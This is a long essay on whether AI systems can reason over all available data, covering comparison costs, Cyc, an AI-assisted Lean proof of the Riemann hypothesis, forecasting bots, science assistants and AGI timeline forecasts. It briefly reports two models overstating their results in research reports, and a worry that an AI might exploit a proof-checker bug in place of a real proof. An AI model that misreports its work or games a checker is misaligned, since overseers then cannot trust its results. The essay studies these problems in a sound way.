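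Published results may also be wrong. Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis reported in 2012 that scientists at the drug company Amgen had tried to confirm 53 landmark laboratory studies of cancer and succeeded with six. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a rule engine needs a way to isolate conflicting entries. Probabilistic models can weigh them instead, but someone has to estimate how reliable each source is. A larger collection contains more errors as well as more evidence, and finding contradictions is one of the tasks that get harder fastest as it grows.

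### What it costs to compare everything

Three million papers, fewer than a tenth of the entries in PubMed, would contain 30 billion tokens if each paper had 10,000. At one dollar per million tokens, processing them all once with a language model would cost $30,000.

Finding contradictions between papers takes more than reading each one once. Three million papers form about 4.5 trillion pairs. At 20,000 tokens per pair, comparing every pair would mean reading about 90 quadrillion tokens, which would cost $90 billion.

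Current prices vary widely around one dollar. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens for the company's most capable public model. According to ClaudeFast, Haiku 5.5, the cheapest current Claude model, costs 10 cents for inputs of up to 100,000 tokens. The costs of input alone are then:

| Task | Haiku 5.5 | At $1 per million | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every paper once | $3,000 | $30,000 | $240,000 |
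| Compare every pair | $9 billion | $90 billion | $720 billion |

Batch processing cuts the price by 50% for customers who can wait for their results, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform*. Putting more papers into each input saves much more. A window of a million tokens holds about 100 papers, which form 4,950 pairs, so Fable 5.2 could cover all the pairs in about 900 million inputs for $7.3 billion. But it would have to detect any contradiction among 4,950 pairs at once, which is the kind of task on which scores fall fastest as texts get longer.

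Comparing summaries would cost even less. If a model first reduced each paper to 200 tokens, Haiku 5.5 could compare every pair of summaries for $180 million, but it would find only contradictions between claims included in the summaries. Alternatively, a search program could pick the 100 papers most similar to each paper, leaving at most 300 million pairs, which Haiku 5.5 could compare in full for $600,000. The search might well match two papers that disagree about the same drug, but it would be less likely to match a paper on fish oil with one on Raynaud's disease.

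Every affordable way to compare papers requires selecting which ones to compare or what to keep from each. Three facts can matter only when combined, as the scan, the blood test and the pharmacy record did, but comparing every group of three papers with Haiku 5.5 would cost about $13.5 quadrillion, more than 100 times the world's yearly economic output.

Prices are falling, but estimates of how fast vary enormously. Roodman and Bye (2026), writing for Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that prices fall 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $90 billion comparison would cost about $3 million after four years. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured price changes in 2025 and 2026 in several ways. The price of an unchanged model fell by only about 10% a year, and at that rate the same reduction would take a century. Adjusted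 for quality improvements, prices fell by about half each year, and the reduction would take 14 years. The cost of completing a task stopped falling, because newer models used more tokens per task.

These figures measure different things. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Their measure suits the task of checking two papers for a contradiction in one respect, since the task requires a fixed level of ability and a user can switch each year to the cheapest model that has it. But a better model can reach a benchmark score at a lower cost partly by reasoning more briefly, whereas every model has to read the same 20,000 tokens in two papers. Reading has become much cheaper with the least expensive models. Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, cost $1 per million input tokens, while Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million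 for inputs of up to 100,000 tokens. The price of Fable, among the most expensive models, fell only from $10 to $8 between its last two versions.

If reading did become 13 times cheaper every year, a fixed budget would each year cover 13 times as many papers as the year before, if the system read each paper once. It would cover 3.6 times as many if the system compared every pair of papers, and 2.4 times as many if it compared every group of three. In the worst case, the ideal reading might require the system to consider every possible combination of papers. Each additional paper doubles the number of combinations, so the same budget would then cover only three more papers each year.

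## What working systems have shown

Every system built so far reasons from only a selection of the available data. In the oldest large attempt at a general reasoner, people selected all of that data by hand.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started Cyc in 1984 to give a computer common sense. The project had no learned perception. Its staff turned things that everyone knows into statements of formal logic, and a reasoning program drew conclusions from them. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) gives some examples: Isaac Newton is dead, an apple falls if you let go of it, and an apple is not bigger than a person.

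Lenat expected the hand-coding to be temporary. He predicted that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments (Liu, 2025, *Obituary for Cyc*). In 1986 he estimated that this would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years. By the time of Lenat's *CYC* (1995), about 100 person-years of work had produced roughly a million handwritten axioms. Liu says Cyc eventually reached about 30 million assertions, after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, but the predicted breakthrough never came.

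These totals suggest that Cyc never taught itself on a large scale. Up to 1995 the staff added about 10,000 axioms per person-year. After that the average was about 15,000, although the two counts may define an axiom differently. If Cyc had started learning from books, the number of axioms per person-year should have risen sharply.

General reasoning also turned out to be slow. Lenat and Gary Marcus, in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), describe more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs inside Cyc, each fast on one kind of problem. Cyc did have some practical uses. At the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, it helped researchers turn questions about past patients into database queries.

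Cyc failed as an attempt at general intelligence. Its failure is weaker evidence against explicit knowledge in general, because one company ran the project, kept most of the knowledge private and seldom entered Cyc in public tests. Nobody outside the company can say how many everyday questions its 30 million assertions would have covered. Language models have since learned much of the same common sense from text, so there is now little reason to encode it by hand again.

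### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), he released 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language, instead of an ordinary paper.

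Alpöge and Claude proposed the argument, and Lean checked it. The system needed almost no perception, because Claude had learned mathematics from text and the proof builds only on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that Lean's users maintain.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared a day later, lists four things that needed checking. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two programs confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several independent proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted every step.

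The independent checkers mattered because Lean's own checker could contain a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked, but he still wrote a checker with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. His checker was one of those that accepted Alpöge's proof.

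An argument this long can't be relied on unless every step is checked. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a check of the 1,484,729 definitions, lemmas and other declarations on which the main theorems depend. If each had a 99.999% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 15 would be wrong on average, and the chance that all were right would be about one in three million.

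Because proofs can be checked, mathematics is also the most favourable field for an AI that proposes ideas. As with AlphaProof, a wrong step wastes only time, and a successful proof can serve as training material.

Another advantage of mathematics is that no unread paper or later discovery can overturn a valid proof, whereas a single pharmacy record overturned the doctor's conclusion in the cancer case. Claude therefore needed to find enough relevant facts, but did not need to use all the available data.

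As with the olympiad problems, people still have to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, examines a collection of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that there was Lean code could easily have assumed so. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code, because of a sign error.

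Accounts differ on how much Claude did by itself. In the announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two methods that had worked together in a simplified setting, and guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI could not have produced the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician.

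Marcus may be right about this proof, since nobody has tried the same problem with the same model and without Alpöge's help. But some major results of 2026 needed less help. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of its algorithm for 3-SAT, which refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. We can't tell from either case how often such attempts fail, because companies rarely list the problems their models don't solve.

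Mathematicians are also certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true but do not yet understand why. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof still lacks proofs in ordinary mathematical language for thirteen of the statements it uses. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, which should make the ideas easier to extract.

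### Forecasting

Forecasters assign probabilities to outcomes that nobody knows yet, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter. Any fact may be relevant, and forecasters have to find the relevant ones themselves. The answer also can't have been in a model's training data. Forecasting therefore comes closer than any other regularly run test to reasoning from whatever is known.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI forecasters ("bots") with professionals who have excellent records on the site. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes most bots as language models inside a program that guides them through research. According to its maker, the bot that won the spring 2026 tournament runs several news and web searches in parallel, takes screenshots of the pages that will settle the question, and has a model interpret the images. It then combines several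 forecasts.

In the comparison reported in Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, ten professionals and the ten best bots forecast the same 99 questions. Metaculus picked the bots by their scores on other questions, so that a bot could not make the team through luck on the shared ones. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

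For a question whose answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

If the bots had said 50% and the professionals 61%, the bots would score about −20. That was their average in the second quarter of 2025. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

| Round | Bots' average score against professionals |
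|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A lead of 0.26 points is like saying 50.13% when the other team says 50%. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. But a tie in a sample of this size doesn't prove the teams are equal, because Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of about six points. The professionals could be ahead by roughly the difference between 53% and 50%, or behind by as much.

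The series is also uneven, because the score depends on the questions and the human team as well as the models. The bots fell further behind from late 2024 to mid-2025 even though the models were improving. Individually, people still do slightly better. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

Other comparisons point the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a separate benchmark on which the best AI systems are probably level with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported three bots in the top five on 20 August. AI systems finished in the top two places, according to AFP in October. De Neufville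 had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close. (He works with a company that makes one of the bots.)

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that an AI that follows market prices will overreact whenever the market does. It also cites the professionals' large leads on Metaculus, but the results from spring and summer 2026 no longer support that point. Its objection that Metaculus asks only short-term questions is stronger. A bot that predicts next month's petrol price well may be bad at predicting the effects of a law over ten years, and nobody can check those predictions until the ten years have passed.

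In the spring round, Metaculus ran eleven bots on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different ways of searching for news, including no search. The scores were so close that chance could explain any difference, even between the bot with no search and the one with Metaculus's usual news service. This result is more worrying for the question of using all available data, because on these questions, at least for that model, a good sense of how often things change may have mattered more than finding the latest facts. Metaculus encouraged its own bots to rely on that sense by advising them to give extra weight to the status quo.

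Forecasting bots now match excellent human judgement on short-term questions, but their scores don't show whether they found the relevant evidence. To test whether the bots use the data available to them, researchers could remove a decisive news report from their sources and check whether their forecasts change.

### Systems that read papers and analyse data

Scientific assistants search large bodies of material and produce statements that a person can check one at a time. Kosmos, from the American company Edison Scientific, is a well-documented example. A researcher gives it a dataset and a goal. For up to 12 hours, some agents (language models that can use tools) write code to analyse the data while others search the literature. They exchange results through a structured record that the company calls a world model, which is closer to a shared notebook than to LeCun's predictor. The final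 report links each statement to the code or paper behind it.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, estimate that a typical run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. They had independent scientists check 102 statements from three reports:

| Kind of statement | Correct |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Claims about the literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
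| Interpretations that combine results | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

The third row matters most here because the reasoning layer's job is to combine findings. Its figure is also the least certain, since it is based on only 19 statements. Even so, a scientist reading such a report would have to treat its conclusions much more cautiously than the analyses behind them. The 1,500 papers are far more than a person could read in a day, but they are about one in 23,000 PubMed entries.

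Google's AI co-scientist (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Towards an AI Co-Scientist*, 2025) concentrates on hypotheses. Agents based on the language model Gemini propose explanations, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and revise the winners. In its best-known case, the system was asked how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had spent years finding the answer but had not yet published it. The system correctly proposed, as its top hypothesis, that the DNA is carried in shells that attach to the tails of many different viruses.

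Michael Le Page then reported in *New Scientist* (2025) that the system had received a 2023 paper in which the same team described these pieces of DNA taking viruses' tails. One of the scientists, José Penadés, said that all the parts had already been published in different papers and that the system had put them together. The feat therefore resembles Swanson's work on fish oil more than an independent discovery. It is good evidence that a language model can draw a conclusion that the literature contains only in pieces, but weaker evidence that it can judge which material is relevant, because the scientists chose the question and supplied one of the most important papers.

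The co-scientist also suggested existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia. Some of them slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory, but many substances that do this later fail in patients. For both systems, a few striking successes are weak evidence of how a hypothesis picked at random would fare, so the checks on ordinary statements from Kosmos are more useful.

### Doing AI research

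AI research should suit AI systems better than medicine does, because its experiments run on computers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a method of training neural networks as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports.

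Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and their training data already included the human method. Once people publish the answer to a test of invention, new models learn it, so researchers can't use the same test to measure progress across successive generations of models.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, including writing the code and running the experiments, but the people who had done the original research rejected both results. Two failures are too few to estimate a success rate, because an agent that produced acceptable work half the time would still have a one in four chance of failing on both questions.

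### Factories, robots and roads

Perception is a much larger part of the problem in the physical world, and a mistake there can hurt somebody. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. Models in the robot turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The robot succeeded 96% of the time in this proof of concept. That is impressive for a real factory, but a production line repeats the same task all day. If each attempt had an independent 96% chance of success, the robot would complete 20 in a row without a failure only 44% of the time.

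A model without special training for robots can now control one too. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. A simulation also leaves out worn joints, bad lighting and people who walk in front of the robot. This test therefore measures breadth in simulation, whereas the other robot result measures reliability on a narrow range of tasks with real objects.

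Waymo's driverless cars have by far the longest record of any such system. They combine cameras, radar and laser scanners with detailed maps, and as of November 2026 they were giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 18 crashes with injuries for every 100 that comparable human drivers would have had.

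In the same month, California barred the cars from freeways. Several had driven into a closed construction zone, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. These incidents are consistent with the injury record, which averages over millions of ordinary miles where quick reactions and constant attention prevent most crashes. Freeway closures are rare, and a driver has to infer from a few parked police cars that the usual rules no longer apply.

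Selman illustrated this kind of inference with the cyclist in football kit. The incident alone isn't enough to tell whether the car failed to recognise the patrol cars or recognised them and drew the wrong conclusion. An engineer could find out by replaying the scene with the correct descriptions supplied by hand. Waymo's total mileage doesn't help, because a system can drive many millions of miles without meeting a particular combination of circumstances.

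### Is the gap widening?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. Their main evidence on open-ended tasks is the rejected research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects far more from AI than they do and fears it far more, makes a similar distinction in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to anything "you can definitely test".

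It is hard to deny that there is a gap between how well AI does on work that can be checked and on work that needs interpretation. Within half a year, AI systems went from a moderately famous problem in geometry to the most famous one in mathematics, while expert reviewers turned down both research papers. In the Kosmos results, too, the statements that a scientist could check against code were right much more often than the interpretations.

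It is less clear whether the gap is growing, because nobody has measured performance on open-ended work over time. Kirgis and colleagues tested one generation of models on two questions. A verdict of "rejected" also doesn't show how close the work came to passing, so open-ended work could be improving steadily and still fail every review.

Forecasting is hard to reconcile with the claim. Any kind of evidence may be relevant to a forecast, yet the bots' deficit shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year. Kapoor and colleagues could correctly reply that forecasts are easy to verify once the date arrives. But then the important distinction is whether a task ends with a clear score, which has little to do with how much information a system must consider.

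Epoch AI's test raises the opposite problem, because the models did badly even though a training method can be scored clearly by training a network with it and measuring the result. Each trial cost money and time, and no program could assess halfway through whether an idea was promising, whereas Lean checks every step. How soon, how cheaply and how completely people can check a result may therefore predict success better than whether they can check it at all. If so, medicine would be among the hardest fields to master by trial and error, which fits Zitnik's contrast between mathematics and biomedicine.

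Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with newer models. To settle the question, they would need to give models and human researchers the same fresh problems each time, similar in difficulty to the earlier ones. The same reviewers should grade all the work on a scale, instead of accepting or rejecting it, without knowing whether a person or a machine did it. A gap that kept widening on that scale would support their claim, and one that closed as quickly as the gap in forecasting did would refute it.

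## Forecasts of when such systems will exist

Hardly anyone has forecast when an AI will be able to reason over all available data. Most published forecasts are about AI that does people's work as well as they do, or much better, and these forecasts concern different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the time until a system with certain abilities exists, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until AI runs AI research without people.

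These forecasts have little bearing on the reach reading, which requires only that a system can fetch any item. Whether it can depends mostly on file formats, contracts and privacy law. A hospital could make nearly all its own records fetchable with 2026 software. Even an AI that outperformed every doctor could not fetch notes that another hospital is not allowed to share.

These forecasts bear more on the use reading, because a machine that does a doctor's job better than doctors do must be good at finding relevant facts. But they compare machines with people, and few emergency doctors read all 359 notes in a median chart, so an AI could outperform them and still miss the old kidney note quite often. The forecasts also usually cover every occupation, or every office job, and a system could meet the use reading in one hospital long before it could replace lawyers and architects. A date for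 human-level AI could therefore be too early or too late as an estimate of when a system will meet the use reading.

Nobody has published a forecast of when an AI will use all available data in the ideal sense. The strongest form of that ideal can't be achieved, because it requires Solomonoff's method, which no computer can carry out.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible. This meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to assume that science continued without a major disruption, and to ignore whether anyone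 would use the machines. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

Other respondents, who were asked about occupations instead of tasks, gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. Yet an occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. The occupation question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case first may have made people more cautious.

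A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents saw probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave a number of years for each. The other half saw numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and gave a probability for each. For the question about tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away (roughly 2040) in the first format and 34 years away (roughly 2057) in the second.

The method of combining answers also affects the date. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. As an extreme example of why averaging matters, suppose 49% of researchers are sure that human-level AI will arrive in 2035, and 51% are sure that it will arrive in 2095. The average probability jumps to 49% in 2035 and stays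 there for 60 years, so the 50% date is 2095. If two in every hundred researchers switch from 2095 to 2035, the 50% date becomes 2035. Real opinions are more spread out, but wherever the average curve is shallow, a small change of opinion moves the date by years. The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 may therefore reflect a smaller change of opinion than it suggests, although Grace and colleagues found that the shift was too large to be due to chance among people who had been given the probabilities.

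The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates. They also acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting. AI Impacts ran the survey again in late 2024, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

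*AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, a report published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, includes a survey question about method rather than dates. Of the 475 people who took part, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI as capable as people in all areas.

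That result supports hybrid systems only weakly, though it is often cited in their favor. A respondent could doubt that scaling is enough because they expect a new way of training networks, with no separate symbolic part. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach. Since then, companies have trained models much more heavily to reason, write code and use tools. People can say these changes are refuting the 76% if they see them as more scaling, or that the 76% were right if they think the changes went beyond it.

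### A panel that updates its forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. Its panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, along with members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words to explain their answers.

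The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional better than 90% of their colleagues in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panel members estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that such a system existed, and when this would happen if it did.

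The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would ever happen. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

It would be easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is about

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

To reach 50% overall, the chance on that assumption has to be 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That lies halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the date would be about 2057. (This is only a rough calculation, because it multiplies medians from separate questions, and no single expert need hold both views.)

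The definition leaves out physical work, so it doesn't require a robot that can nurse a patient. A system could also meet it while failing at a tenth of the tasks in every occupation. For a doctor, that tenth could include finding a decisive fact in a very long record, which the use reading requires. Because panel members themselves decide whether AGI exists, the official date could come some years after such a system first exists.

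The survey closed in May, before AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved the Riemann hypothesis. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2023, before language models could do much long reasoning.

### What Metaculus forecasters are predicting

The main Metaculus question on this subject is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). About 1,800 people have made forecasts on it. In October 2025, their combined estimate was October 2033. By mid-March 2026, it had moved about 13 months earlier, to September 2032, according to a copy saved by Longterm Wiki. A related question about a "weakly general" system, which has easier tests, had an estimate of August 2027 in October 2025.

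These dates are much earlier than the panel's, partly because Metaculus set different tests, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reprints. A single system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation, with text, images and sound, while judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-style programming problems at the first attempt.

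Matthew Barnett wrote the question in 2020, when all four tests looked hard. The exam questions are now easy for the best models, but the model car test requires skilled robot hands, so the date depends partly on progress in robotics. None of the tests requires a system to search a large body of records for the facts that matter, so a machine could pass all four and still fail the kidney-note test. A machine could also meet the use reading but fail the model car test because it lacks robot hands.

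Manifold, a website where people bet with play money, shows an average date of 2036 for the same question. That is later than the Metaculus date, but a small chance of a very late date raises an average more than a median. For instance, if bettors gave a 90% chance to 2030 and a 10% chance to 2090, the average would be 2036 and the median would be 2030.

### Extending a trend

Another method is to measure how fast AI has improved and assume that the pace will continue. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, is one of the most careful measures. It combines scores from many benchmarks by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so that a model gets more credit for doing well on a harder test. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reports a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The previous record was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch found in September 2026 that the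 best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years.

If this continued for four more years, the best score in November 2030 would be

174 + 4 × 14 = 230.

But nobody knows what a model with a score of 230 could do. No point on the scale corresponds to a doctor's ability or to reliable use of a million records. The index also includes only abilities that benchmarks measure, and benchmarks mostly use tasks with clear answers, at which AI does best. Two models with the same score may differ greatly in how well they handle long texts. The jump from 169 to 174 equals about four months of progress at the usual rate, which is too little to show whether the trend has become steeper.

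The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to get from trends to an event. It forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". Roughly, this is the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They then extend several trends:

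| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's skill at choosing research directions in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
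| Keep only those runs of their earlier model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

All of them now think this researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most depend on what Anthropic and METR reported about a single company. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are too early. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such reports may be too optimistic. Their earlier model also did badly. Less than three months before, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026. They list possible reasons but reach no firm conclusion, so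 it is hard to know how far to trust a corrected version.

Mowshowitz largely agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also warns that with exponential growth, a slight difference in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

An AI researcher of this kind would indirectly affect how soon an AI could use all available data. It might soon design better ways to search records, or models that reliably compare thousands of documents. It could test those designs on a computer, using artificial records whose right answers are known. But it could not give itself permission to read another hospital's files, and it would have to wait a year to see how patients respond to a drug over that time.

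### What individual researchers expect

Several well-known people changed their forecasts in November 2026. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. By mid-November such revisions were in the news, and Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

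Many of these people were responding to one another and to the same METR report and mathematical results. Ten revised forecasts in a month are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent forecasts of the same date.

Patel's inference from mathematics to other fields is also somewhat doubtful. If progress depends on how quickly results can be checked, AI should match the best mathematicians well before it matches the best oncologists, and "every field by 2030" leaves little time between the two.

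Ege Erdil, a researcher who has studied the economics of AI, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He gave a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves the research that produces better AI, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that research on software alone is unlikely to sustain such a process, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and adding researchers doesn't add chips.

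Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether ideas or experiments limit AI progress. A million tireless AI researchers would speed up progress enormously if ideas are the limit, but most of them would be waiting for computing time if experiments are. Evidence over the next year could help settle the question. If ideas are the limit, progress should keep accelerating even if a company's supply of chips grows slowly, whereas if experiments are, the acceleration should fade until more chips arrive.

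Companies also set targets. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. A target is partly a forecast, because engineers know things about their unreleased models that outsiders don't. It is also a way to motivate staff and attract investors, and the company decides what counts as meeting it.

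*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 LeCun called language models useful but said they would not lead to real intelligence. He argued that a small child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. In a talk on 12 November, which NetEase's *LeCun：AI 研究者应放弃四条技术路线，别把重点放在 LLM 上* (2026) prints in Chinese, he added that a 17-year-old can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while engineers with millions of hours of driving data still have no car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people, but he gave no date in that talk. He also thinks "artificial general intelligence" is a meaningless goal, because human intelligence is specialised.

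LeCun measures intelligence by how quickly a system copes with something new and how little data it needs, which is almost the opposite of using all available data. A machine that learned to drive in three hours, as he hopes one will, could still be no better than a teenager at finding one fact among a million records. A language model with good search tools might be able to use all available written records without ever learning to drive. So if LeCun is right about language models, forecasts for robots should be later, but forecasts for an assistant that works with documents need not change much.

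Bengio's proposed system is nearer to the ideal reading, since it is supposed to weigh all its training data together. He told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that building it need not take a decade because it is close to current designs. He was estimating how long his own system would take to build, not predicting that its probabilities would be accurate by then on questions as hard as those in the cancer case.

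### How earlier forecasts turned out

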